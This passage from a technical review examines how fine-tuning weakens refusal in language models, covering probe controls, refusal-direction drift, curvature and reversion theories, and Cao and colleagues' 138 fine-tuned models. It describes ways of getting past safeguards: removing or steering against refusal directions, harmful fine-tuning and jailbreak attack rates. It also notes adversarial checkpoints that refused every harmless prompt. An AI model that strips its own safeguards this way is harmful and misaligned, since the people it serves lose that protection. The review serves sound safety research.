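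The final token is a more specific problem. To find that it explained the harmfulness projections in 71 of 75 training runs, *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* grouped each run's projections $p_i$ by final token and computed the share of the variance that the grouping explains:

$$\eta^2 = \frac{\sum_g n_g (m_g - m)^2}{\sum_i (p_i - m)^2}$$

Here $m$ is the overall average and $m_g$ is the average for the $n_g$ requests that end in token $g$. In those 71 runs, $\eta^2$ was between 0.97 and 0.99, so two requests with the same final token had nearly the same projection whatever they asked for. In the other four runs, $\eta^2$ was at most 0.05. A likely cause of the high values is that 84% of the harmful requests used to compute the directions ended in a word, compared with 19% of the harmless ones.

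If harmful and harmless requests end with different punctuation, harmfulness could seem to survive fine-tuning when it hasn't. Training on ordinary data probably does little to change how a model encodes a full stop, so a direction that mostly detects punctuation would still separate the two kinds of request even if the representation of harm had changed. Matching requests by length doesn't solve this problem. Cao and colleagues found nearly perfect separation in 202 pairs of requests with equal word counts, but the requests in a pair could still have ended with different punctuation.

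The simplest precaution is to end every request in both sets with the same punctuation mark. Researchers can also correct the projections afterwards by subtracting from each one the average for requests ending in the same token. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* compared models on the same request and found that the model with the higher projection onto its refusal direction tended to refuse more often. The correlation was 0.58 with or without this correction. For the harmfulness direction, the corresponding correlation never exceeded 0.14 in absolute value.

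### Movement unrelated to safety

The first word of the answer depends on the hidden state at the template's last token, so training on new answers is likely to change that state whether or not it affects refusal. Cao and colleagues found that even in fine-tuned models that still refused, this state had moved by a median of 0.84 times the distance between the harmful and harmless averages. Any frozen probe at this position might therefore become worse at separating harmful from harmless prompts.

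A control probe shows how much of the loss is specific to harmfulness. The researcher trains a second probe on the aligned model to detect an unrelated property, such as request length (which Cao and colleagues used), and applies it unchanged to the fine-tuned model. If both probes lose the same share of their separation, the loss is not evidence that fine-tuning damaged the representation of harmfulness in particular. The two probes should use the same layer and token. They should also start with similar separation, since a weak signal may not shrink at the same rate as a strong one.

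Another control is to fine-tune a second copy of the model in the same way, but on data that shouldn't affect the behaviour being measured. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained two models on medical advice and varied the share of subtly harmful advice from none to all. The copies trained only on correct advice show the effect of fine-tuning without harmful data. Harmful advice made the models much more likely than correct advice did to comply with harmful requests and give self-interested answers.

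### Information the model doesn't use

In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang pointed out that a probe for grammar might learn the task itself instead of revealing something the model had learned. They proposed control tasks, which give each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. A probe can do well on such a task only by memorising the labels. Selectivity, their name for the gap between a probe's accuracy on the real task and its accuracy on the control task, is better evidence of what the model has learned than accuracy alone.

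Harmfulness probes are usually linear, which limits memorisation. But hidden states have thousands of coordinates, so a linear probe trained on only a few hundred requests can fit almost any set of labels. Researchers should therefore score probes on new requests. A control task for harmfulness could give each topic a random label and test the probe on new requests about the same topics. These checks matter most for refit probes, since a frozen probe isn't trained on the fine-tuned model's hidden states.

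Even a selective probe doesn't show that the model uses what the probe finds. Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues showed in 2021 that models can encode properties that are irrelevant to the task they were trained on. Probes can likewise separate harmful from harmless requests even in base models, which haven't been trained to refuse.

Steering tests more directly whether a model uses a representation. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* steered one of its billion-parameter models along the refusal direction while the model answered jailbreak prompts. The model failed to refuse 48% of the time without steering, 74% with two standard deviations of the direction subtracted, and 21% with two added.

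*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compared 36 datasets of different behaviours and found that steering was more effective where separation along the difference in means, measured by $d'$, was larger. This correlation across behaviours doesn't establish that a model uses any particular direction. For a claim about drift, researchers should steer both the aligned model and the fine-tuned one, because a direction can lose its effect on behaviour even if its separation is unchanged.

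### Directions shared with ordinary ability

A change along a safety direction might also affect abilities unrelated to safety. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested whether five Llama and Qwen models have a subspace specific to safety. For each weight matrix, they subtracted the base model's weights $W_0$ from the aligned model's weights $W_A$ and used a singular value decomposition to rank the directions of the difference by size. The top $k$ directions, collected in $U_k$, are the candidate safety subspace.

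They then fine-tuned the aligned model on maths problems or on harmful answers. With $\Delta_T$ as the resulting change in the weights, they kept either the part inside the subspace or the part outside it:

$$W_{\text{inside}} = W_A + U_kU_k^{\top}\Delta_T, \qquad W_{\text{outside}} = W_A + (I - U_kU_k^{\top})\Delta_T$$

The top directions increased the effect of training on both maths and harmful answers. If the subspace were specific to safety, the part of the update inside it should matter more for harmful training than for maths. The share of each update that fell inside the subspace was also about the same for both kinds of training, and about the same as for random subspaces of equal size. The table gives the results for Llama 2 7B with half of the directions kept. Accuracy is for the model trained on maths, and the harm score, from 1 to 5, is for the model trained on harmful answers.

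| Part of the fine-tuning update kept | Maths accuracy | Harm score |
|---|---|---|
| None (the aligned model) | 0.20 | 1.74 |
| Inside the top half of the alignment directions | 0.26 | 2.61 |
| Inside a random half of the alignment directions | 0.25 | 2.09 |
| Inside a random subspace of equal size | 0.25 | 2.15 |
| All of it | 0.30 | 3.41 |

The effect is less symmetrical than the paper's summary suggests. In Llama 2, the top directions carried 52% of the increase in harm, compared with 21% to 25% for the random choices. For maths, the figures were 60% and 50%. At least in this model, alignment directions may therefore matter somewhat more for harmful training, though they are clearly not exclusive to it.

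A further experiment used training data that was 20% harmful and removed the part of the update inside the subspace. Harmfulness and maths ability fell together. Removing the top directions reduced maths ability more than removing random ones, for a similar reduction in harm. The experimenters also measured how much the main subspaces of different weight updates overlap. In every layer of every aligned model, some other pair of updates overlapped more than the alignment update and the harmful one did.

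They made a similar comparison with activations, using 5,000 prompts from each of three datasets. The main subspaces for maths problems and harmful prompts overlapped more than chance would predict, and sometimes more than the subspaces for two sets of harmful prompts. They concluded that safety is not linearly separable, which goes further than the evidence. If harmful and harmless requests varied widely along the same 50 dimensions, and differed by a small fixed amount along a 51st with little variation within each group, their main subspaces would overlap almost completely, yet a linear probe could separate them perfectly. They also recorded activations at the last token of the model's answer, not at the two positions where researchers usually measure harmfulness and refusal.

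The causal evidence for refusal directions is strong by comparison. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* removed each model's own refusal direction in 12 small models. The models failed to refuse 22% to 30% of plain harmful requests before the removal and 80% to 98% after it. Removing a random direction instead, in three of the models, changed this share by at most 2.5 percentage points.

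Ponkshe and colleagues accept that such directions exist in a given model. They dispute a stronger claim, which some defences depend on, that a stable subspace encodes only safety and that developers can protect or edit it without affecting anything else. Their results are a good reason to doubt this claim, but not to doubt that researchers can find a refusal direction and measure how it changes. To tell whether a change is specific to safety, researchers should also test the fine-tuned model's ordinary abilities and compare the direction with random ones.

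### Counting refusals

Most drift studies compare an internal measure with the refusal rate, so an error in the refusal rate can make the two seem to match when they don't, or hide a real match. The easiest way to count refusals is to search the answers for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I can't".

This method can count helpful answers as refusals. Varshney at first measured a refusal rate of 37.5% on harmless requests. In 23 of the 24 answers counted as refusals, the model had apologised for something else, such as being unable to summarise a passage that was missing from the prompt. The passages had been lost when Varshney loaded the data, and fixing this lowered the rate to 5%.

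Fine-tuning can cause the opposite error, a missed refusal, because it changes how a model phrases its refusals. Cao and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B, after training it on Alpaca, how to grow antibiotic-resistant bacteria at home. The model answered that this "is not recommended". Their judge, another language model, counted the answer as a refusal, but a search for stock phrases would have missed it. Kaplan argues that a scoring method's errors cancel out in the comparison if they are the same before and after fine-tuning, but those of a phrase search won't if fine-tuning changes the phrases.

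Language-model judges are better but still need checking. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, four models failed to refuse 48% of jailbreak prompts according to the judge, but 30% according to human labels for the same answers. Judges may also become less reliable as a model changes. Cao and colleagues' two judges agreed on 98.7% of answers after LoRA training, but on 93.3% after full fine-tuning, which weakened refusal more.

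For models that reason before answering, the refusal rate also depends on whether reasoning is switched on. In Kaplan's experiments, internal measures of one such model changed steadily as the share of harmful training data rose. With reasoning on, which was the default, its answers at shares up to 75% were no different from those of a copy trained on correct advice. When reasoning was switched off, its answers changed steadily too. Testing only the default setting could have suggested that the internal drift had no effect on behaviour.

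### Controls for a claim of drift

A study that claims fine-tuning changed a model's representation of harmfulness or refusal should report:

- the number of requests per class, and the split-half cosine in the fine-tuned model;
- results on matched requests with the same final token, and on requests from sources that played no part in finding the direction;
- the accuracy of a text-only classifier on the same requests;
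- the retention of a control probe at the same layer and token;
- the same measurements on a comparison model that went through similar training but still refuses;
- the effect of steering in both models, with random directions of equal strength for comparison;
- a test of ordinary ability before and after fine-tuning;
- human labels for a sample of answers from both models, and the reasoning setting.

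A study that claims nothing changed should also state the smallest change it could have detected.

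## How the refusal direction moves during training

The refusal direction turns fastest at the start of fine-tuning. Researchers found this by comparing checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, with the aligned model. It is less clear whether a larger change makes a model less safe, or why training on data unrelated to safety moves the direction at all.

### Ten epochs of ordinary training

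Du and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B on 6,659 reasoning problems with worked solutions and 10,000 general instructions. They trained for ten epochs (passes through the data), using LoRA at rank 8 on the attention matrices. During training, they tracked the cosine similarity between the current refusal direction and the original one.

The refusal direction drifted in all three models, and the largest change came in the first epoch. It kept moving after that, but only slightly in the last five epochs. In both Llama models, drift tended to increase with depth. In Qwen2, drift was largest in the middle layers, though it was also large near the output.

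Du and colleagues attribute the early change to the high training loss at the start, which produces large weight updates. This is plausible, but their first measurement comes after about 16,700 examples, so the direction could have turned within the first few hundred or steadily over the whole epoch.

All three models became much less safe. The attack success rates below are averages over six sets of harmful prompts, four of which use jailbreaks. The harm scores, which GPT-4o assigned on a scale from 1 to 5, cover plain requests from AdvBench and one jailbreak template, SAP30.

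| Model | Attack success, before and after | Harm score on plain requests, before and after | Harm score on SAP30, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 6%, 61% | 1.03, 2.02 | 1.01, 4.29 |
| Llama 3 8B | 6%, 71% | 1.11, 2.64 | 1.00, 4.76 |
| Qwen2 7B | 19%, 69% | 1.06, 2.32 | 2.03, 4.79 |

The models lost much more of their resistance to the jailbreak than of their tendency to refuse plain requests. The attack success rates may be too high because they come from a phrase search, but the harm scores also rose.

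To test whether drift causes the loss of safety, Du and colleagues penalised changes in the training examples' projections onto the original refusal direction. A light penalty throughout training reduced the drift and cut Llama 2's attack success rate from 61% to 29%. A strong penalty applied only in the early epochs cut it to 20%. This is good evidence that early changes along the refusal direction contribute to the damage. But the penalty would also prevent all the hidden states from shifting together, so the result doesn't show that rotation in particular is responsible. They also found that extra epochs of ordinary training made the models even less safe, so safety can keep falling after most of the rotation is over.

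### A thousand steps of harmful training

Asif and Mohammadi Amiri took measurements at much shorter intervals. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on only ten synthetic harmful examples and compared its hidden states with the aligned model's refusal subspace. The values below are for ReFT, a method that freezes the model's weights and trains small edits to its hidden states. They don't name the training data for this table, but they present the table as a further result of the ten-example experiment.

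The table uses the four subspace measures defined earlier. Projected length is the length of a harmful request's hidden state inside the original subspace, scaled to start at 1.

| Step | Alignment | Projected length | Subspace drift | Interference | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 7% |
| 100 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 11% |
| 200 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 17% |
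| 400 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 23% |
| 700 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 31% |
| 1,000 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 41% |

Alignment is the projected length divided by the hidden state's total length. By step 1,000, the projected length and alignment had fallen to 0.68 and 0.69 of their original values, respectively. The total length therefore barely changed, and harmful requests activated the original refusal subspace less strongly.

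Nearly half of the subspace's rotation came in the first tenth of the run. The drift score was 0.07 by then, which is an average cosine of 0.93, or about 22 degrees, and it ended at 0.31, or about 46 degrees. Some of the early jump may be sampling noise, which the score of 0 at step 0 doesn't include. Alignment avoids this problem because it uses the original subspace throughout. It also fell fastest early on, by 0.12 in the first 200 steps and 0.16 in the next 800. The attack success rate rose by ten percentage points in the first 200 steps and by another ten in the last 300, so it didn't slow down in the same way.

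Interference started at 0.12. A change in a random direction would score about 0.03 for a four-dimensional subspace in a model of this size, so harmful training affected the refusal subspace more than chance would predict from the start. By the end, almost half of each step's effect, measured by length, fell inside that subspace.

Asif and Mohammadi Amiri measured how far the refusal representation drifted at five layers and found the most drift at layer 16 (0.31), compared with 0.21 at layer 8 and 0.22 at layer 24. In a very similar model, Du and colleagues found that drift grew with depth. The studies used different training methods, data and definitions of the refusal representation, any of which could explain the disagreement.

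The activations also became less evenly spread within the subspace. For each harmful request, Asif and Mohammadi Amiri computed what share of the activation fell on each of the subspace's four coordinates. The largest share averaged 0.31 before training and 0.53 after it. They take this as a sign that refusal had come to rely on fewer directions, which would make it easier to disrupt. However, they report an average entropy, a measure of evenness, of 1.25 after training. With four coordinates and a largest share averaging 0.53, the average entropy can't exceed 1.21, so at least one of these values doesn't match the paper's definitions.

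The subspace may also not be specific to refusal. An alignment of 0.91 means that four of the 4,096 dimensions contain about 83% of the hidden state's squared length. A share this large probably includes much that all requests have in common.

### Whether more drift means less safety

In the ReFT run, every measure of drift rose along with the attack success rate. Anything that grows steadily during training would have done the same, so a single run can't show that drift causes the loss of safety. Comparing runs that drift by different amounts is more informative.

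In *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*, Lan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of the base model Mistral 7B. They used ordinary fine-tuning on conversations for one copy and adversarial fine-tuning with R2D2 for the other. R2D2 trains the model to refuse a pool of attack prompts and keeps updating the pool with new attacks. Both runs used LoRA with the same budget and random seed.

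The table shows the attack success rate on a fixed set of attacks and the share of safe but alarming-sounding XSTest prompts that each model refused. The reference for each run is its first checkpoint with stable refusals, which is step 30 in the adversarial run and step 5 in the ordinary one.

| Checkpoint | Attack success, adversarial | Attack success, ordinary | Safe prompts refused, adversarial | Safe prompts refused, ordinary |
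|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0% | 64% | 100% | 28% |
| Step 50 | 0% | 51% | 100% | 6% |
| Step 100 | 0% | 57% | 100% | 8% |
| Step 250 | 4% | 59% | 66% | 8% |
| Step 500 | 25% | 58% | 23% | 8% |

The early adversarial checkpoints resisted every attack by refusing everything. At the reference checkpoint and at step 50, the model gave no useful answer to any of 60 harmless prompts. Later checkpoints gave more useful answers but were also easier to attack.

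By step 500, the refusal subspace had turned by up to 43 degrees in the adversarial run and 53 degrees in the ordinary run, each measured from its own reference. Lan and colleagues conclude that the amount of drift doesn't explain robustness, because more attacks succeeded against the model that drifted more. This rules out the idea that adversarial training works by moving the subspace further, but drift could still reduce safety.

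The changes within each run are better evidence. In the ordinary run, the subspace turned by 53 degrees while the attack success rate fell slightly, from 64% to 58%. In the adversarial run, the subspace turned less, but the attack success rate rose from 0% to 25%. So the size of the rotation didn't even predict whether attacks would become more or less successful. But this evidence comes from one base model with one seed, and the model in the ordinary run had little safety to lose.

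The gap in robustness also depends on using a fixed set of attacks. When Lan and colleagues generated new attacks against the adversarial model at step 500, one method succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 25% for the fixed set. They didn't generate new attacks against the ordinary model, so its true disadvantage may be smaller than it appears in the table.

They also looked for the layer and template token where refusal could best be controlled at each checkpoint. They computed a difference in means at several of these positions and rejected any direction whose removal changed the model's predictions on safe prompts too much. In the adversarial run, the best remaining direction was at layer 23 or 24 up to step 100, and at layer 0 from step 250 onwards. In the ordinary run, it had moved to an early layer by step 50. Measuring drift at one fixed layer would miss this kind of change.

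Lan and colleagues call this a relocation, but the direction at layer 0 behaves very differently from the one it replaced. It scored about 0.20 for controlling refusal, compared with 0.97 for the earlier direction. Removing a refusal direction usually raises the attack success rate, but removing this one at step 500 cut the rate from 25% to 0.3%. Removing a three-dimensional subspace at the same layer raised refusals of safe prompts from 23% to 97%. This looks to me more like the later layers losing a usable direction than one refusal mechanism moving to the start of the network. Late layers could still separate harmful from harmless requests, but the directions there had larger side effects on safe prompts.

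Distance is an even worse guide to safety when measured across the whole hidden state. *Safety Anchor* (2026) measured how far hidden states moved from those of the aligned model. Ordinary training on a harmless task moved them further than a harmful run that restored dangerous behaviour. Within the harmful run, the distance stayed at about 35 between steps 120 and 480, while the harmfulness score rose from 12 to 59. A defence that limits only the total distance would therefore restrict ordinary learning and could still miss a harmful change.

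### How training on one request affects another

The effect of a single training step on a single linear layer gives a simple explanation of how unrelated data could move hidden states along the refusal direction. Let the layer turn an input state $h$ into an output $y = Wh$. For a training example, let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $y$, so that moving $y$ against $g$ lowers the loss. The gradient with respect to the weights is $gh^{\top}$, and one step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ gives

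$$W \leftarrow W - \eta\, g h^{\top}.$$

Another request with input state $h'$ now gets a different output, even though the model didn't train on it. The change in its output, and the part of that change along a refusal direction $r$ of length one, are

$$\Delta y' = -\eta\,(h \cdot h')\,g, \qquad r \cdot \Delta y' = -\eta\,(h \cdot h')(r \cdot g).$$

The shift is therefore large if the two requests have similar input states and the training example pushes the output along $r$. If either dot product is zero, the other request doesn't move along $r$.

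The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose $\eta = 0.001$ and $r \cdot g = 2$, and training repeats the same step 20 times without changing $h$ or $g$. Suppose also that the model refuses when the projection onto $r$ is above 2.

| The other request | $h \cdot h'$ | Shift per step | Projection before | Projection after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, similar state | 83 | −0.166 | 4 | 0.68 |
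| Harmless, similar state | 79 | −0.158 | 0 | −3.16 |
| Harmful, dissimilar state | 9 | −0.018 | 4 | 3.64 |

The model now answers the harmful request with the similar state and still refuses the one with the dissimilar state.

States at the template's last token probably have a large part in common, because the token starts from the same embedding for every request. If each state is the sum of a shared part $m$ and a part specific to the request, and the specific parts are orthogonal to each other and to $m$, then the states $h$ and $h'$ for two different requests have dot product $h \cdot h' = \lVert m \rVert^2$. If $m$ has length 9, the dot product is 81, even though the states have nothing else in common.

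Two findings suggest that the specific parts may overlap too. Reblitz-Richardson found that hidden states use far fewer dimensions where the template ends than inside the text. Ponkshe and colleagues found that prompts with different safety implications activate overlapping representations, although they measured this at the end of the answer.

In the example, the gap between the harmful and harmless requests with similar states hardly changes, falling from 4 to 3.84. In general, if $\delta$ is the difference in means at the layer's input, one step changes the difference in means at its output by

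$$-\eta\,(h \cdot \delta)\,g.$$

The shared part $m$ moves every request by the same amount, so it cancels out when one average is subtracted from the other, and only the smaller term $h \cdot \delta$ can change the refusal direction. This term shrinks or widens the gap between the averages if $g$ lies along $r$, and rotates the direction if $g$ is at right angles to $r$. A model could therefore stop refusing because of a shared shift, which Du and colleagues' cosines would miss. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri report projections for harmful requests only, so their results can't distinguish a shared shift from a smaller gap.

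The derivation explains how an effect spreads between requests, but not why ordinary training should push along $r$. If the first word of the training answer is "Sure", the loss gradient for any other word's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) equals the probability the model gives that word. Training therefore pushes "Sorry" down with a gradient of 0.98 on a harmful example where the model gives it a probability of 0.98, but only 0.001 on a cake recipe where its probability is 0.001.

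This difference helps explain how ten harmful examples can do so much damage. It also means training on ordinary data does little to directly lower the probability of refusal words. Any larger effect would have to come from overlap between $r$ and something else the training changes, such as how answers usually begin.

LoRA changes the formula slightly. It usually starts with $B = 0$ and a random matrix $A$, so the first step changes only $B$, and the other request's output moves by $-\eta\,(Ah \cdot Ah')\,g$. Multiplying by a random matrix roughly preserves which states are similar, so the same reasoning applies with some added noise. In a full model, updates to earlier layers also change $h'$, training averages over batches of examples, and most optimisers rescale the gradient, so the formula is a guide to which requests a step will affect but can't predict the size of the effect over a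 whole run.

### Reversion towards earlier behaviour

The one-step formula allows shifts in either direction along $r$, but fine-tuning on ordinary data tends to weaken refusal. *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (2026) proposes that the order of training explains this. Pre-training and other early phases are long and shape most of what a model does, and later safety training moves the model only a short distance from that state. Under this hypothesis, further training tends to pull the model back toward its earlier state, even if the new data has nothing to do with safety.

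To test whether fine-tuning moves an aligned model back towards its earlier state, the experimenters defined a reversion direction, $v_{\text{rev}}$, which points from the aligned model's representations towards a reference for that state. They then fine-tuned the aligned model and measured the cosine similarity between the change in its representations and $v_{\text{rev}}$. The similarity was 0.43 after one update and 0.65 by step 20, and all 24 measurements exceeded the 99th percentile for random directions. This test is easy to pass. Hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others, so even two unrelated changes could overlap more than random directions do.

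Blocking the direction provides stronger evidence. Preventing movement along $v_{\text{rev}}$ reduced the rate of harmful answers after 100 steps from 19.0% to 8.5%, with little loss on the training task. The cosine changed from 0.65 to −0.21. The negative value means the model ended up slightly further from its earlier state than when it started, whereas only removing the movement would have left the cosine close to 0. Some of the benefit may therefore come from pushing the model away from that state.

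The experimenters don't claim that $v_{\text{rev}}$ is the only direction that matters for safety, or that they observed the earlier state itself. Their results therefore don't show that $v_{\text{rev}}$ is the same as the refusal direction, or even close to it.

Fine-tuning can bring back a model's earlier behaviour without returning its weights to their earlier values. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026), the experimenters wrote a steering direction into models' weights and then fine-tuned them. The models often moved back towards their original behaviour, but training had undone only 0.4% of the edit on average, and never more than 2%. The updates were 2.9 times as large along the steering direction as along random ones, but the changes along that direction were nearly at right angles to the ones that would have reversed the edit (the average cosine was 0.07).

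*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that models which lose their safety behaviour through fine-tuning relearn it much faster than they first learned it. This is another reason to doubt that models fully revert, because a model back in its original state would learn no faster than before. Some effect of the safety training must remain, even when the model's answers no longer show it.

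### The curvature argument

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, offer an explanation of why ordinary fine-tuning often makes models less safe, based on weights instead of hidden states. The effect is puzzling because, if safety depends on a small number of directions among billions of weights, an update for an unrelated task should almost always be nearly at right angles to them and do little harm.

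Their answer is that training doesn't follow a straight line. The gradient changes as the weights change, so a path that starts at right angles to the safety-sensitive directions can bend towards them. If $g(\theta)$ is the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at weights $\theta$, and training starts from $\theta^*$, then after a short training time $t$ the weights have moved by

$$\theta(t) - \theta^* = -t\,g(\theta^*) + \frac{t^2}{2}\,\nabla g(\theta^*)\,g(\theta^*) + O(t^3).$$

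The first term is the initial direction of training, and the second is the bend. The argument requires three conditions:

- Safety is sensitive to only a few directions in the weights, and changes along them are costly.
- The initial gradient $g(\theta^*)$ has almost no component along those directions.
- The bend $\nabla g(\theta^*)\,g(\theta^*)$ does have a substantial component along them.

An invented example has the same structure. Let $x$ be a weight that matters for the task and $y$ one that matters for safety, both starting at 0. The fine-tuning loss is $-x + cxy$, and the safety loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda y^2$. At the start, the gradient for $y$ is $cx = 0$, so training at first changes only $x$, which grows roughly as training time $t$. The gradient for $y$ is then about $ct$, so $y \approx -\tfrac{1}{2}ct^2$ and the safety loss is about $\tfrac{1}{8}\lambda c^2 t^4$. With $c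 = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 100$, the safety loss is about 0.5 at $t = 1$ and 8 at $t = 2$.

Springer and colleagues derive the same fourth-power law for language models. Doubling the training time would multiply the loss of safety by 16, which could make a gradual process look like a sudden failure. A defence that only removes the safety-sensitive part of the initial gradient would not prevent this loss, because the training path bends toward safety-sensitive directions later.

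The derivation rests on strong assumptions. The aligned model's answers to safety prompts must already match the ideal ones exactly, though Springer and colleagues say a weaker condition would do. Training must also follow the gradient in infinitely small steps. In addition, the bounds as the paper states them leave an error of the order of the cube of the distance moved. Since that distance grows in proportion to $t$, the error can be of order $t^3$, which is larger than $t^4$ early in training. The law therefore seems to need another condition to keep the error small.

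Springer and colleagues tested parts of the theory on Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B. They estimated the safety-sensitive directions from 100 safe answers and found that a few directions did account for most of the sensitivity. They then fine-tuned each model on seven datasets and measured how far the weight changes overlapped with those directions. With full fine-tuning, harmful datasets and bad medical or financial advice generally produced more overlap than ordinary data. With LoRA, overlap had no clear relation to how harmful the data was.

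These tests don't establish the central claim, that the path bends towards the sensitive directions during training. Overlap at the end of training would also be high if the path had headed towards them from the start. Springer and colleagues didn't measure the bend because doing so requires too much computation for models of this size.

Their harm scores, from 1 to 5, also fit the theory unevenly. Full fine-tuning on 100 ordinary maths problems raised Qwen's score from 1.24 to 3.42. Explicitly harmful training raised it to 3.98, not much higher, although ordinary datasets had much less overlap than harmful ones. LoRA training on the same maths problems left Llama's score almost unchanged, at 1.10 compared with 1.11 before. Springer and colleagues say the loss of safety is inevitable under their three conditions, but the Llama result suggests that ordinary fine-tuning doesn't always meet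 them.

Other evidence is also hard to reconcile with a path that starts safely and bends later. In *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion*, representations were already moving along the reversion direction after one update. Ponkshe and colleagues found that completed fine-tuning updates overlapped with the main alignment directions no more than expected by chance. Neither result is decisive, because neither study used the sensitive directions that Springer and colleagues define. A direct test would record the safety loss every few steps during ordinary fine-tuning and check whether it grows about sixteenfold whenever the training time doubles.

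## Benign fine-tuning: what 138 fine-tuned models show

Ordinary training data can lead a chat model to answer requests it used to refuse. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. After they trained Llama 2 7B Chat on Alpaca for one epoch, the share of harmful test requests whose answers got the worst harmfulness score rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. They suggested that the model might be forgetting its safety training, or that training it to be helpful might work against being harmless, but they tested neither idea.

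If fine-tuning erases a model's representation of harmfulness, the model's hidden states should no longer separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Cao and colleagues tested this in 138 fine-tuned models, using frozen probes at the two positions where Zhao and colleagues had found representations of harmfulness and refusal.

### The experiment

Cao and colleagues fine-tuned each of eight chat models on five benign datasets. The models have 8 to 32 billion parameters and come from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Gemma and OLMo families. One of them, Qwen3-30B-A3B, is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. Among the datasets, Alpaca and Dolly contain general instructions with answers, Code-Alpaca contains programming instructions with answers, GSM8K contains maths word problems, and MedQA contains medical exam questions.

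Each LoRA run lasted 200 steps and used 1,600 examples. Running each combination of model and dataset with three random seeds produced 120 fine-tuned models. The other 18 are versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B fine-tuned with all weights updated, using only the three instruction datasets.

They took 720 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench, and 720 harmless ones from parts of Dolly and Alpaca that they had kept out of training. They fitted the probes on 60% of each set and used the rest for every reported result. Two language models judged each answer to a harmful request, labelling it as a refusal, a deflection (such as a lecture or a safe alternative), compliance, or incoherent text. Harmful compliance is the share of these answers that the main judge labelled as compliance. A fine-tuned model counts as having weakened refusal if this share rose by at least 10 percentage points.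 Refusal weakened in 84 models and not in the other 54.

How much fine-tuning weakened refusal depended heavily on the type of data. In the seven models that weren't mixture-of-experts, Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21 LoRA runs, Dolly in 18 and Code-Alpaca in 15. Maths and medical training usually changed compliance with harmful requests by only a few percentage points, but GSM8K raised it by 23 to 35 points in OLMo-2-13B. Two Code-Alpaca runs on Qwen3-14B that differed only in their seed produced models that complied with 36% and 10% of harmful requests, so a developer can't assume that repeating a safe training run will give a safe model.

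### Results at the two positions

The table gives the range of results for each model, including retention, the share of the aligned model's separation that the frozen probe keeps.

| Model | Compliance before | Compliance after, refusal weakened | Retention at request | Retention at template, refusal kept | Retention at template, refusal weakened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% | 34–59% | 1.00–1.06 | 0.89–1.02 | 0.27–0.34 |
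| Qwen3-8B | 3.1% | 23–34% | 1.01–1.03 | 0.62–0.89 | 0.44–0.53 |
| Ministral-8B | 24.3% | 46–92% | 1.00–1.07 | 0.69–0.96 | 0.44–0.49 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7.3% | 18–24% | 1.03–1.13 | 0.42–0.94 | 0.33–0.37 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 1.0% | 12–48% | 0.97–1.04 | 0.46–0.93 | 0.20–0.45 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.4% | 13–36% | 0.97–1.01 | 0.51–0.85 | 0.35–0.49 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1% | 13–22% | 1.00–1.02 | 0.88–0.99 | 0.57–0.76 |
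| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.7% | 11–22% | 1.00–1.04 | 0.78–0.91 | 0.41–0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, full | 0.7% | 54–84% | 0.98–1.05 | – | 0.23–0.26 |
| Qwen3-8B, full | 3.1% | 41–71% | 1.02–1.07 | – | 0.32–0.41 |

At the request's last token, the frozen probe worked about as well in every fine-tuned model as in the aligned one. Retention was between 0.97 and 1.13, AUROC never fell below 0.9987, and accuracy at the old threshold was at least 97.7%. After training on Code-Alpaca, one Ministral-8B model complied with 92% of harmful requests but still had a retention of 1.03. Across all 138 models, retention at this position was barely correlated with the rise in compliance (rank correlation 0.16). This is strong evidence against the forgetting explanation, at least for requests like these.

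At the template's last token, median retention was 0.38 in the models that weakened refusal and 0.87 in those that kept it. Harmful requests had moved towards the harmless side, while harmless requests had not moved. With its old threshold, the probe missed a median of 39% of harmful requests in the models that weakened refusal, compared with at most 3% at the request's last token.

Models that lost more at the template also tended to show a larger rise in compliance. The rank correlation between retention and the rise in compliance was −0.87 across all the models, and between −0.93 and −0.69 within each of the eight original models. For all eight, every fine-tuned version with weakened refusal had lower retention than every version that kept it. This result depends a little on the 10-point threshold for counting refusal as weakened. It holds for seven of the eight with a threshold of 5 points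 and for six with a threshold of 15.

Some correlation is expected, because a model about to begin a list of instructions must be in a different state at this token from one about to apologise. But the two groups of models began to differ between 30% and 69% of the way through the layers, and in five of the eight models the difference was visible by the halfway point. The change therefore isn't confined to the last few layers, where the model selects its next word.

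The relationship between retention at the template and compliance varies by model. Qwen3-32B kept 0.57 to 0.76 of its separation in runs that raised compliance by 11 to 20 points. Five Gemma runs kept only 0.42 to 0.50, but their compliance rose by at most 8 points. A developer could use retention to compare fine-tuned versions of one model, but not to compare different models.

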